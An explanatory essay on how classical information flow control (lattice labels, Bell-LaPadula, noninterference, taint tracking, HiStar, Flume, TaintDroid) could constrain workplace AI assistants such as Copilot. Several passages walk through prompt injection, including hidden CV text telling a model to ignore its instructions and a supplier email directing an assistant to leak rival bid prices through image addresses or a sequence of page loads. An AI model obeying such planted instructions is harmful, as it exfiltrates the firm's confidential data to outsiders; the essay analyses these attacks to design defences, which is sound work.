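# Classical information flow control as a basis for permission-aware AI assistants

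## Permissions, AI assistants and the ways data crosses a boundary

Information flow control is a set of computer security methods for governing what happens to data after a program has read it. Each piece of data carries a label that records who may read the data or how trustworthy its source is. Every copy and summary of the data keeps the label, and the system checks it before anything leaves. Computer scientists developed the idea in the 1970s, mostly for military computers that each held secrets at several classification levels and served people with different clearances.

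Workplace AI assistants have brought the same problem into ordinary offices. These programs, built around a language model, search a company's files and messages, answer employees' questions from what they find and, increasingly, send emails and edit documents. They are useful because they read widely, but that also means they can show a sentence from a private file to someone who should not see it. The products check permissions mainly when the assistant fetches a file, and most of the problems described below arise later.

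### From a question to an email

Suppose Dana, who runs a bridge project at an engineering firm, asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize where the project stands and email the summary to the team. Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook and the rest of Microsoft's office software. According to Microsoft, Copilot first searches the company's data through an interface called Microsoft Graph and adds what it finds to the request, a step called grounding. It then passes the enlarged request to the language model. The added material can come from emails, files, chats and meetings, as well as from the web and anything the user attaches, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. After the model writes its response, Copilot may search again, run security and compliance checks and generate commands for the app, a stage Microsoft calls post-processing.

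Copilot checks permissions when it searches, retrieving only what the signed-in user may already open. For Dana, the search might return the project plan, which the whole team can read; an email from the finance department about two planned redundancies, which went to Dana and one director; and a message from an outside supplier. Dana may read all three, so they all enter the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next words. Unless the designers add something further, nothing in that text shows who else may read each part.

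OpenAI's help page *Company knowledge in ChatGPT* assures customers, as Microsoft does, that the assistant can reach only what each user may already view in the company's connected systems. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes two ways of enforcing this limit. An ordinary connected app fetches material from the source when the user asks a question, and only the relevant snippets enter the context. A "sync" app builds a search index in advance and, where an administrator manages it, copies the source's permissions into the index along with the text, refreshing both every hour. Someone who loses access to a file may therefore still be able to find it through the copied permission until the next refresh.

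Dana also asked for an email. To send it, the model has to call a tool by writing a structured request, which the software around it carries out. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork can send email, post in Teams, schedule meetings and create files, with the same access as the user's own account. Before many such actions, it shows a preview and waits for approval. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* tells users to verify the recipients and the content, and says that they are responsible for whatever Copilot does on their behalf. For recurring tasks, however, Copilot may collect the approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended, which means the user approves messages before they are written.

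Security engineers call any place where data leaves a system a sink. Emails and chat posts are obvious sinks. A web address can also be one, because a program has to send the address to a server to load a page or an image, and the address can have data written into it.

### Who sets the rules

The permissions on a shared drive are an example of discretionary access control. The owner of a file decides who may open it, and the system enforces that decision by checking the requester's name against a list. *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems* (Jordan, 1987), written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, gives the standard account of this approach's weakness, which is that on most systems a program that runs for a user inherits all of that user's access rights.

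In Jordan's example, Doe keeps a sensitive file and has set its access list so that nobody else can read it. Drake writes a utility program with a hidden second function. Drake also creates an empty file that Drake can read and Doe's programs can write to, then persuades Doe to try the utility. When Doe runs it, the program has Doe's rights. It copies the contents of the sensitive file into Drake's file and then finishes its advertised job. The access lists permit every step, and Doe notices nothing.

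Mandatory access control adds rules that an organization sets centrally and that owners, users and programs cannot override. In Jordan's second version of the story, the computer recognizes two levels, sensitive and non-sensitive. Doe works at the sensitive level and so does Doe's file. Drake has no clearance for sensitive data, so Drake's file is non-sensitive. The utility, running for Doe, takes on Doe's level. It can still read the sensitive file, but when it tries to write to Drake's, the system refuses, because a program running at the sensitive level may not write to anything below it. (The formal models behind this rule are where the proofs come from.)

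The rule applies regardless of what the program writes, so the hidden function cannot get around it by disguising the data. It would also stop the utility from sending Drake something harmless, such as a lunch order, which is a first sign of the drawbacks of such rules. Jordan proposed using them alongside access lists. In a classified environment, a reader needs both a clearance, which is the mandatory part, and a need to know the particular document, which is the discretionary and much finer-grained part.

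Like Drake's utility, an assistant working for Dana has Dana's rights and can write to other people. It needs no hidden function to leak data, because a summary written in good faith will disclose the redundancies in the finance email to the team just as surely. Jordan thought access lists were adequate for restraining honest users and preventing accidental disclosure. That view was reasonable when people opened and copied files by hand, but it is harder to defend when an honest user can pass on a paragraph without having seen the document it came from.

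### The confinement problem

Fourteen years before Jordan's guide, Butler Lampson of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described the general problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). In his example, a customer gives data to a service, meaning somebody else's program, because the service needs the data to do its job. Access control can't stop the service from passing the data to the service's owner, because the customer granted the access on purpose. The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller.

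Lampson listed several ways a service could leak a user's data to the service's owner. The service might keep the data until its owner asks for it, write it to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It might encode a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see. It might open and close a file in a pattern that another program can detect, or vary its load on the machine so that a program running at the same time can read the slowdowns as a signal. Lampson sorted these into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.

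Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly prevent leaks, but Lampson dismissed the rule as impractical, and an assistant whose job includes sending email could not follow it. Lampson's workable alternative allows a confined program to call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. The confined program must keep no information from one use to the next. Its caller must determine everything it puts into legitimate and covert channels, a principle Lampson called masking. Enforcing masking on covert channels can take a lot of resources, so a customer willing to tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting how much information those channels can carry.

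Current assistants look poorly confined when measured against those conditions. Microsoft advertises that Copilot's responses grow more relevant as it builds up a picture of the user's work, which conflicts with the requirement to keep nothing. Cowork's approval preview resembles masking, since the user sees the message and its recipients before it is sent. But it works only if Dana reads the draft closely and remembers that the line about staffing came from an email the team never received. A label would record that fact without relying on Dana's memory.

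Lampson also observed that a customer who gets wrong results from a service can complain, but a leak generally leaves no sign. Any count of known leaks is therefore a minimum for the actual number.

### Prompt injection

So far nobody has attacked Dana's assistant. An attacker could do so with prompt injection, an attack peculiar to language models, by placing text in an email, web page or file that the model acts on as if its user had written it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed commands into a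 form that expected a name. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, so it has no such separation to enforce. David C therefore calls the model "inherently confusable", thinks that nobody may ever fully fix the problem, and advises designers to focus on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do once an attack succeeds.

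Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) give the same advice in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, drawing on the traditions of computer security. A model that refuses 99% of improper requests still allows 1%, and an attacker can search for requests that succeed. The researchers want ordinary, predictable software to do the checking, with complete mediation, the long-standing requirement that every access and every output pass through the check. They also explain that filtering out instructions will not work, because an assistant often has to follow instructions it finds during a task, such as a tool's documentation. Useful instructions differ from attacks largely in where they came from, which a label can record.

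However, their paper contains a warning against carrying mandatory rules over unchanged. A developer can declare in advance which permissions a phone app needs because the app has a fixed purpose, but an assistant does not. To comment on an issue in a software project, an assistant needs access to that issue's page and permission to write in one text box. If it is then asked to summarize the issue, it needs different permissions, and by then its context may already contain text from strangers. A person or a system therefore has to work out the right rule for each request.

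### Four ways to fail

People use "data leak" for several kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another, so four kinds need separate names.

Excess permission is the most mundane way for data to cross a boundary, and it involves no malfunction. Years ago, somebody in the firm's personnel office saved the salary review in a folder open to all staff, and nobody noticed because nobody went looking. A trainee now asks the assistant what engineers at the firm earn, and the assistant finds the file and answers. The trainee had permission, though nobody meant to give it. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that security experts see this as the real problem with Copilot: it shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that includes a great deal. If a label copies the folder's access list, it will contain the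 same mistake.

When a rule is skipped, the organization has set the right protection but the product fails to apply it, which is a failure of complete mediation. For example, the firm's administrators forbid the assistant to summarize anything marked confidential. Because of a programming error, the assistant ignores the mark on files attached to calendar invitations and summarizes a confidential attachment.

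Dana's email is a case of wrong recipient. Dana was allowed to read the finance message, and the assistant read it properly on Dana's behalf, but the summary that went to the team included the redundancies. Checking Dana's access could not have caught this, because the recipients' permissions were the ones that mattered. The same problem arises wherever several people share one assistant. Microsoft now offers workspaces where people and AI agents work together with shared context, as well as agents that have their own identity instead of using an employee's. If five people share a workspace, an answer based on the asker's permissions may include information that the other four aren't allowed to see.

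Injected exfiltration requires an outsider, in this case the supplier. The supplier's message to Dana contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for the assistant to find the rival bids for the steel contract and load an image from a web address with the prices written into it. When the assistant does so, no image appears, but the request leaves the prices in the log of the supplier's server. Attacks of this general kind work on real products. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes three related methods, together named ReLeak, for stealing data through Copilot. The failures can also compound, because an attacker who takes over an assistant can use every excess permission its user has.

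For each of the four, the questions are whether labels and centrally set rules would have stopped the data, and how much useful work they would also have stopped. A proof can settle the first question for every possible input, but only for a design where the labels are correct and nothing bypasses the checks. A controlled test measures both for a working assistant, but only on the tasks and attacks the testers included. Incident reports show that a failure happens in real products, but not how often. Surveys give a rough idea of how common the conditions for that failure are, limited by how well the responding organizations know their own systems.

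## What the classical models of information flow prove

Dana's summary drew on a plan that the whole team could read and an email that only Dana and one director could read. To decide who may see the summary, a system needs a rule for labelling text made from several sources. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) derives such a rule from simple facts about what programs can do.

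### Combining labels

In Denning's model, objects such as files, program variables and users hold information, and processes move it from one object to another. Each object has a label, called its security class. The policy consists of a flow relation, where A → B means that information labelled A may move into an object labelled B, and a combining operator, where A ⊕ B is the label of anything computed from one input labelled A and another labelled B. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

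An organization cannot choose these two parts freely, because programs could exploit any inconsistency. Suppose data may move from A to B and from B to C, but not from A to C. A program could still move data from A to C through B, so a consistent policy must either allow A → C or forbid one of the two steps. The operator ⊕ is constrained too. If a system allowed the assignment c := a + b but refused c := a, a program could set b to zero and obtain a anyway, so A must be allowed to flow into A ⊕ B, and likewise B. If A and B may each flow into C, then A ⊕ B may too, since a program could copy both inputs into C and combine them there. These constraints make A ⊕ B the least label at or above both A and B, called their join. An ordering in which any two labels have a join, and also a greatest label at or below both, is a lattice.

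Military levels form the simplest lattice. They run from unclassified through confidential and secret to top secret. The join of two levels is the higher one, so a report that draws on a confidential file and a secret file is secret.

With reader sets, a more restrictive label is a smaller set. Suppose A, B and C may read one file, while B, C and D may read another. Anything derived from both may go only to B and C, the intersection. Adding A would expose the second file to someone who may not read it, and adding D would do the same for the first. Removing C would be safe but stricter than necessary. In the case of Dana's summary, if the director can also read the plan, the join of the labels on the plan and the finance email is the set containing Dana and the director. A check at the moment of sending would stop the email because the rest of the team is outside that set.

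The lattice also simplifies checking. Permitted flows are transitive, so a system that checks each operation separately has in effect checked every sequence of them. For systems built on permission tables, by contrast, Denning cites a proof by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that no general procedure can decide whether an access right will ever leak.

### No read up, no write down

Military computing already had rules of this kind. Bell and LaPadula developed the best-known model at MITRE, a research contractor to the US government, and reported their first results in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973). In its later form, the model has two central rules. A program may read a file only if its user's clearance is at least as high as the file's classification ("no read up"). A program reading at one level may not write to a lower one ("no write down"). The model also keeps ordinary access lists in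 force.

"No write down" guards against programs like Drake's utility in Jordan's story, which reads nothing above Doe's clearance and so gets past "no read up". The rule would seem unnecessary if only people were involved, since anyone trusted with secrets can presumably be trusted to write a public memo.

Denning showed in a few lines why the pair is sufficient. The program has its own label, p. It may read from a only if a → p, and write to b only if p → b. Any information that travels from a to b has taken two permitted steps, so a → b also holds. The argument is very appealing for anyone trying to contain a language model because it assumes nothing about what happens inside the program, which could be malicious or too complicated to analyze.

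Builders of real systems found "no write down" too strict and exempted certain programs, which they called trusted subjects. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer thought this unnecessarily dangerous, because an exempt program could do anything. They wanted designers to write a precise policy for each exception and prove that the system obeyed it.

### System Z

In Bell and LaPadula's model, a state of the computer is secure if every access in progress obeys the rules. They proved, in the Basic Security Theorem, that if a system starts in a secure state and every operation turns a secure state into another secure state, the system stays secure. Developers took this as a reason for confidence in systems based on the model.

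McLean's *Reasoning About Security Models* (1987) challenges confidence in the Bell-LaPadula model's Basic Security Theorem with an imaginary computer named System Z. Whenever anyone requests access to anything, System Z's only operation downgrades every user and file to the lowest level, records the permission and grants the request. Nobody is then reading up or writing down, because only one level is in use. Every state is secure by the model's definition and the theorem applies, yet everyone can read everything.

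McLean concluded that a definition of security can't rest on states alone and has to restrict how the system moves between them. The theorem gives little assurance, because its proof is a simple induction and a similar proof would work for a system that let people read data above their clearance. An obvious repair is tranquility, the principle that labels do not change while in use. McLean found no such principle in the 1976 exposition of the model, and noted that one of its example rules breaks it.

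Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, replied that the model was an abstraction, like Newton's account of the planets, and was never meant to capture everything people mean by security. Designers who did not want System Z's operation could rule it out by requiring tranquility, a property that Bell said was already in the original 1973 report. Strong tranquility forbids any change of label, and weak tranquility allows a change only at the request of someone authorized to make it.

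Bell also argued that a mass downgrade can be legitimate. In his example, a forward observer carries a computer into the field, and the specification requires a way to destroy its secrets if capture is imminent. The machine overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. According to Bell, numerous approved systems had a function like this.

The example supports McLean's case as much as Bell's. Overwriting the files makes the downgrade safe, but, as Bell acknowledged, the model does not represent the overwriting. It represents only the relabelling, which is the same whether the files are empty or full. So a proof in this style depends on who can change labels and under what conditions. If employees can mark a document "public" to get past an annoying block, or the assistant can do it for them, every later check will pass.

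McLean raised a related problem about memory. If a program retains what it has read, it can write secrets to a lower-level file once its own level is lowered between tasks. If it retains nothing, "no write down" is stricter than necessary. An assistant that builds up a picture of its user's work retains information, so lowering its level would allow this kind of leak.

### Integrity

The rules described so far do not stop bad data from moving upwards. Under Bell and LaPadula's rules, a program with no clearance may append false information to a top secret file, since that reveals no secrets. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this later in the 1970s by reversing the rules. In his model, each file and program has an integrity level that records how far to trust it. A program may not read data with a lower integrity level than its own or write to anything with a higher one.

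In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic put secrecy and trustworthiness labels into one lattice, ordered by how tightly the system restricts the use of the data. Public data from a trusted source is at the bottom, where anyone may use it for anything, and secret data from an untrusted source is at the top. Joins move up this ordering, so a text made from several sources is as secret as the most secret source and only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy one.

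Integrity labels can limit the harm from a prompt injection like the one in the supplier's message to Dana. Biba's strict rule would forbid a trusted assistant to read the message, which would make the assistant useless for email. Under a looser rule, also Biba's, the assistant may read the message, but its integrity level then drops to the message's level. After that, it can't write to anything that requires trust, such as the firm's payment records, even if the model follows the hidden instruction.

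### Noninterference

Rules about reading and writing describe a mechanism. Goguen and Meseguer wanted to state the result a mechanism should achieve, independently of how it works. Their definition treats the computer as a machine that receives commands from various users and shows each user some output. Let w be any sequence of commands. Let G be a group of users, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every command from a member of G deleted. Write view(u, w) for what user u sees after the sequence w. Then G does not interfere with another group, H, if

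view(u, w) = view(u, P(w)) for every sequence w and every user u in H.

In other words, the people in H see exactly what they would have seen if the people in G had never used the computer. In Jordan's example, Drake creates an empty file, Doe runs the utility, and Drake looks in the file. On an ordinary computer, Drake finds Doe's secrets there. Without Doe's command, the file stays empty. What Drake sees depends on Doe's command, so Doe interferes with Drake. On the computer with mandatory rules, the file is empty with or without Doe's command.

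In a system with several levels, users at any given level must never interfere with users below it. Programming language researchers apply an equivalent idea to programs. Two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs, whatever the secret inputs were. In Dana's case, the team would receive the same email whether the finance message announces two redundancies or none.

A proof covers every sequence, while a test can try only some of them. The property also concerns pairs of runs, so nobody can confirm it by watching a single run.

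Noninterference has limits, most of which Goguen and Meseguer stated. It assumes that the system knows who its users are. It does not address people inferring secrets from facts they are entitled to know, which may matter a good deal when a language model can do the inferring. It also covers only the outputs included in the formal model of the system. If that model leaves out response times, a program can leak secrets by answering slowly. This would be one of Lampson's covert channels, which Denning also excluded from the lattice model.

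### Explicit and implicit flows

Labelling a whole program is crude. A system that tracked labels through the program's individual steps could allow outputs that had nothing to do with the secret inputs. The difficulty is in deciding which steps move information. Suppose that *secret* is either 0 or 1 in this program:

```
copy := secret
if secret = 1 then guess := 1 else guess := 0
send guess
```

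The first line contains an explicit flow because it assigns the secret value to *copy*. The second line contains an implicit flow. It assigns only constants to *guess*, but the secret determines which one, so *guess* also ends up equal to *secret*.

Taint tracking, the most common way to follow labels while a program runs, passes labels from the inputs of a calculation to its result. It would label *copy* secret and refuse to send it. The constants 0 and 1 carry no label, so taint tracking would send *guess*.

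One might try to repair this by giving anything assigned inside a branch the label of the condition that controls the branch. J. S. Fenton, who designed a machine along those lines, also found a program that defeats the repair when labels change as the program runs. Here *a* is secret and everything else starts out public:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
if not c then b := true
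```

| | When *a* is true | When *a* is false |
|---|---|---|
| After the second line | *c* is false and public | *c* is true and secret |
| After the third line | *b* is true and public | *b* is false and public |

Either way, *b* ends with the value of *a* and a public label. When *a* is true, the leak comes from an assignment the program skipped, so a tracker that follows only executed steps has nothing to label.

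Denning's solution was to analyze the program before running it, find every variable that a branch might change, and raise the labels of those variables whichever way the branch goes. Denning and Denning developed a check that compilers could apply in advance, and proved it correct for the language they studied, in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*. Checking in advance also prevents another kind of leak. A program written to exploit a run-time tracker can deliberately break a rule when a secret bit is 1 and follow it when the bit is 0, so anyone who can see the record of blocked operations can work out the bit. An assistant's refusal messages could leak information in the same way.

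Nobody can run such a check on a language model's choices, because they don't appear as branches in a program. Yet assistants do produce implicit flows. Suppose someone asks Dana's assistant to invite the department to a training course next spring. The assistant has read the finance email, so it omits the two people who will be gone by then. The invitation contains no words from the email, but its list of recipients reveals who is leaving.

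### What taint tracking guarantees

Engineers use taint tracking widely despite this gap, notably in TaintDroid, a tool for phones. In *Explicit Secrecy*, Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues set out to define what taint tracking does guarantee. Their definition reduces each run of a program to the assignments and outputs it performed, in order, leaving out the tests that led to them. This list is then replayed from pairs of starting states that differ only in their secrets. If the outputs match for every such pair, the data flows in that run reveal nothing about the secrets. A program has explicit secrecy if this holds for every possible run.

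The program with *guess* has explicit secrecy even though it gives away its entire secret. In a run where the secret is 1, the list ends with "set *guess* to 1, send *guess*", and replaying that list sends a 1 whatever the secret is.

Neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a program that outputs *secret* if *secret* is 0, and otherwise outputs 0. An observer always sees 0 and learns nothing about the secret, so the program satisfies noninterference. But replaying "output *secret*" from other starting states gives other results, so the program lacks explicit secrecy, and a taint tracker would stop it even though it leaks nothing.

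Schoepe and colleagues proved that taint tracking enforces explicit secrecy, both for a small programming language and for simplified machine code. If the initial labels are correct, any run that the tracker lets continue has no explicit leaks. They also warn that ignoring implicit flows is especially risky when an attacker wrote the program. In *We are Family*, Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld call the gap between lightweight tainting and full information flow control "unsettling" and propose a framework for enforcement that falls between the two.

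Prompt injection gives an attacker much the same power as writing the program. The supplier could instruct Dana's assistant to load one web page if the rival bid is above £500,000 and a different page if it is below. Each page load lets the supplier halve the range of possible prices, so 20 are enough to single out one price among a million. Neither address contains any part of the bid, so taint tracking of the addresses would miss the leak. Bell and LaPadula's cruder method would prevent it, because the assistant could load neither page once it had read the bids.

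### Label creep

The crude method can make labels more restrictive than necessary. Denning describes ADEPT-50, an early time-sharing system that gave each process the join of the labels of all the files it had opened. A join is never lower than the labels that go into it, so once a process opened a secret file, all its later output was labeled secret, even output unrelated to that file. Other programs that read this output became secret too. This is an example of label creep, the tendency of labels to grow more restrictive as data is combined, until people can share very little.

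Reader sets can shrink quickly as files are combined. In a firm of 1,000 people where each file is open to half the staff, chosen independently for each file, two files have about 250 readers in common and ten files have about one. Reader sets in a real firm overlap far more, because colleagues often have access to the same files, but including one private email is enough to reduce the set to two people.

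Label creep occurs because a proof must cover the worst case, in which the output depends on every input. The join is the right label for that case. Often the output depends on only one or two inputs, but a system that can't tell which ones has to assume all of them. If the assistant reads the finance email, finds it irrelevant and writes a summary based only on the plan, the summary still gets the restrictive label.

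Finer tracking reduces the problem, and so does starting each task with an empty memory, as Lampson required of a confined program. Denning pointed out that labels are more flexible, since they let a service keep its non-confidential data between customers and discard the rest. But some useful outputs actually depend on restricted data, and somebody has to lower the label on those.

### Releasing data on purpose

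Declassification is the deliberate release of data to people its label excludes. Schoepe and colleagues give the example of a web server that logs the requests it receives, some of which contain passwords. Logging whole requests violates explicit secrecy, but the program may log the rest of a request if it first removes the password and declassifies what remains. The researchers adapt their definition of explicit secrecy so that an observer can learn something new only at a marked release of this kind.

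Every release is also an opening. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, take the main concern to be that an attacker might subvert the release mechanism and extract more than its designers intended. Myers and colleagues analyze a defense called robust declassification, using a program of one statement:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here *z* is secret and *y* is public. An attacker who can set *x* controls whether the release happens, and one who can change *z*, perhaps by having another secret copied into it, controls what is released. The declassification is robust if the attacker can do neither. An attacker who interferes with the system then learns no more than one who only watches, so a reviewer can judge the releases by how the system behaves when nobody is attacking it. Myers and colleagues proved that a check made before the program runs can enforce robustness for a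 simple programming language.

For an assistant, this means that text from untrusted sources should not influence a release. The supplier's message must not affect whether the bids leave the firm, which bids leave, or where they go. Many ordinary requests, such as "reply to the supplier with whatever figures they need", fail this test. Myers and colleagues therefore allow endorsement, in which somebody vouches for untrusted data and the system treats it as trusted from then on. This gives a weaker guarantee, which they call qualified robustness. Dana's click on an approval preview would be an endorsement. Robustness also does not protect against Dana's own bad judgment, since Dana can send the team the redundancy figures with no attacker involved.

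The remaining question is who may declassify data. In military systems, a security officer has that authority. In the late 1990s, Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed the decentralized label model for organizations where several parties own data and none fully trusts the others. A label in this model is a list of policies, each naming an owner and the readers that owner permits. For example, the finance department might permit Dana and the director, while personnel permits Dana and a manager named Lee. A draft that uses data from both departments carries both policies, so only Dana can read it. If finance adds Lee to its policy, Lee can read the draft too. Finance cannot change personnel's policy, and Dana cannot change either department's policy.

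Decentralized control over declassification suits an office better than a single officer who approves everything. Unlike access lists, it keeps the owner's restrictions attached to the data after someone else has read it. But it does not make a release robust. Myers and colleagues observe that controlling who may declassify stops an attacker from doing it directly, but not from influencing someone who has the authority. An assistant that acts for the finance department and reads mail from strangers is open to such influence.

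### What the proofs assume

All these results take the labels as given. If the salary review's label is mistakenly copied from the open folder, the system is still provably secure when the assistant uses the review to answer the trainee. No theorem about information flow can reveal the mistake, because the labels are the only part of the model that represents what the firm wanted.

The results also depend on complete mediation, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named in 1975. For information flow, this requires checking every operation that can move data, including those that don't obviously do so. Denning considered finding all of these operations the main difficulty in guaranteeing security. Even a certified program can leak data if the language lets it run past the end of an array into memory that belongs to something else, or if the hardware fails. In an assistant, these operations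 include loading an image, previewing a link and opening the attachment on a calendar invitation.

Bell similarly required anyone applying the model to identify every transition the real system can make and describe each one correctly; otherwise, the analysis is worth little. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what the organization needs, writing it down as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They regarded only the proof as purely mathematical, and someone must still verify that the running code matches the model.

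ADEPT-50 lacked the guarantee even though it had labels, a lattice and a running join for every process. According to Denning's reading of its published description, a program with top secret clearance could write to any existing file of a lower class, regardless of what it had read before, so a user could copy a top secret file into an unclassified one.

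## How information flow control fared in operating systems and phones

ADEPT-50 dates from the late 1960s, so engineers have had more than fifty years to learn how label-tracking computers perform in everyday work. Most of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own systems, often written before anyone else had used them. These accounts are still useful because they cover problems that the proofs leave out, such as false alarms, broken features and code that has to be exempt from the rules.

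### Military systems

Adding information flow control to an existing operating system takes so long that the result often falls behind commercial software, according to a research proposal listed on the grants database Grantome.

From 1983 the US government graded secure computers against a standard called the Orange Book, whose upper grades required mandatory labels. Even the highest grades did not qualify a machine to hold every level of secret at once. A simpler arrangement, called system-high operation, does not rely on the labels. It admits only people cleared for the most secret data on the machine and treats all output, even harmless documents, as equally secret until someone reviews it.

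Some programs had to be exempt because their work involves every level. A backup program has to read all the files, and a login program has to start sessions for anyone. On ordinary Unix systems, the login program runs as the superuser, an account that may do anything. A bug in a program like that can undo the protection of the whole machine.

### Asbestos, HiStar and Flume

In the mid-2000s, overlapping groups of researchers at MIT, Stanford and UCLA built three systems meant to make the exempt code small enough to check. Following Myers and Liskov, the systems let the owners of data control its release. Any program can create a new category of protected data, and only that program, or one it authorizes, can declassify data in it. A program can therefore be exempt for one person's files without being exempt for everyone's.

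Asbestos came first, in 2005. It was designed around a web server that kept users' data separate even if the code producing the pages was buggy or malicious. Asbestos changed a program's label automatically when the program received restricted data. Other programs could detect the change, so programs could use labels to leak information. HiStar, its successor, instead required programs to request a higher label.

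*Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*, by Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, illustrates the 2006 system with the virus scanner ClamAV. The scanner has to read a user's private files, but it has more than 40,000 lines of code and needs frequent updates, so checking every version by hand is impractical. On HiStar, a 110-line program called wrap starts the scanner with a label that lets it read the files but stops it from writing to the network or passing anything to the program that downloads its updates. Only wrap can lift these restrictions, which it does to show the scanner's findings to the user.

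The files' secrecy now depends on wrap and on HiStar's kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel has fewer than 16,000 lines of code. A hijacked scanner could still leak data through covert channels, so wrap shuts the scanner down after a set time. Zeldovich and colleagues had no solution for leaks through response times, and they had not yet run HiStar in production.

Compatibility with Unix required further compromises. Unix programs rely on detecting when another program finishes or creates a file, and either event can carry information. HiStar can permit these leaks through explicit exceptions, which the owner of the data may refuse to create. It does not record when someone last read a file, because updating that record would often conflict with flow control by changing something visible to less privileged programs.

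Flume brought similar controls to Linux. In *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007) tested it on MoinMoin, a 91,000-line wiki program. The original program checked read permissions in 41 places, and a programmer who forgot one check could expose private pages. Public records listed at least five recent bugs that let people bypass the access lists.

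The Flume version moves these decisions into a launcher of about 1,000 lines, and the researchers changed roughly another 1,000 lines of the wiki. When someone asks to read a page, the launcher starts a fresh copy of the wiki code with a label that lets its output reach only that person's browser. When someone edits a page, the launcher uses the label of the folder that holds the page. If the code then reads anything more private, it can no longer save to the page.

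The wiki code still contained two of the known bugs, and Flume stopped both from revealing private data. The work also uncovered an undocumented leak. If an employee named Bob tried to create a page called "ReasonsToFireBob" and failed, he could tell that a secret page with that name already existed.

However, some of the wiki's features, including indexing and hit counters, stopped working because they write to files shared by all users, which Flume treated as attempted leaks. Krohn and colleagues could have restored them with programs that declassify the data, but ran out of time. A workplace assistant's search index over everyone's files is a shared file of the same kind, so somebody has to trust the program that builds it and the program that answers queries from it. Flume also relies on all of Linux being secure, and Linux has far more code than HiStar's kernel.

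### TaintDroid

HiStar and Flume put labels on whole running programs. TaintDroid, a modified version of the Android phone system, tracks data inside a program. It labels information from sources such as the location sensor, the address book and the phone's identification numbers. Each variable can hold up to 32 different labels, and TaintDroid also carries labels through files and messages between apps. When labeled data reaches the network, TaintDroid records what kind of data it is, which app sent it and where it went, but does not block it.

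*TaintDroid* (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of 30 apps, chosen at random in 2010 from 358 popular ones that could use the internet and at least one of the phone's location, camera or microphone. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics companies without consent. Seven sent the phone's unique identification number without disclosing this in their terms. In all, 20 apps handled private data suspiciously. Android's permissions did not prevent this, because they controlled whether an app could obtain the location, not where the app sent it.

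By 2012 only 20 of the apps still existed, and 18 of those ran on TaintDroid. A similar fraction misbehaved. A to-do list app called Astrid sent address-book entries to an analytics company when the user put a contact in the name of a task. The leak looks accidental, much like the redundancies in Dana's email, and tracking the label was enough to reveal it.

The researchers compared TaintDroid's reports with recordings of the network traffic and found no false alarms, but only after they stopped labeling the subscriber number on the SIM card. That number includes a few harmless digits that identify the country and phone network, and Android uses them as settings when it communicates other data. This caused label creep, as the label spread to everything sent with those digits and then further through the phone.

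TaintDroid tracks only explicit flows, and Enck and colleagues acknowledged that a malicious app could get around it. Sarwar, Mehani and colleagues demonstrated this in 2013 with a test app on several Android versions, in *On the Effectiveness of Dynamic Taint Analysis for Protecting against Private Information*. They concluded that taint tracking would not protect data from a motivated attacker. The 30-app study therefore shows that the method can catch careless or greedy software that does not try to hide what it does. An assistant working for Dana in good faith resembles that software, but one that follows the supplier's hidden instructions may not.

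### The cost in speed

The slowdown depended on the task. The HiStar figures here compare it with Linux, and the TaintDroid figures compare it with unmodified Android.

| Task | Ordinary system | With flow control |
|---|---|---|
| HiStar: scan a 100 MB file for viruses | 18.7 s | 18.7 s |
| HiStar: compile the HiStar kernel | 4.7 s | 6.2 s |
| HiStar: start a small program by the usual Unix method | 0.18 ms | 1.35 ms |
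| TaintDroid: open an app | 79 ms | 91 ms |
| TaintDroid: take a picture | 2,913 ms | 2,938 ms |

Flume made the wiki 43% slower when people read pages and 34% slower when they edited them. Most of the slowdown came from checking requests to the operating system, each of which typically took 35 to 286 microseconds longer. TaintDroid also has to update labels during calculations, and ran 32% slower on a test of pure computation.

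These delays matter less for an assistant, because a language model often takes seconds to reply. Even a thousand checks at Flume's speeds would add less than a third of a second.

### False alarms from implicit flows

TaintDroid could not simply have tracked implicit flows as well, because doing so causes false alarms. In *Implicit Flows* (2008), King, Hicks and colleagues measured how many. They labeled passwords and keys as secret in three pieces of login code and three of cryptography code, and ran JLift, a tool that analyzes Java programs before they run. They then examined the alarms by hand and counted one as real only if they could confirm that the program could behave as the alarm described.

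JLift raised 887 alarms. Seventeen were for explicit flows, all of them real leaks. The other 870 were for implicit flows, of which 145 were real and 725 false. A tool that ignored implicit flows would have missed 89% of the real leaks in this code, but tracking them produced five false alarms for every real one.

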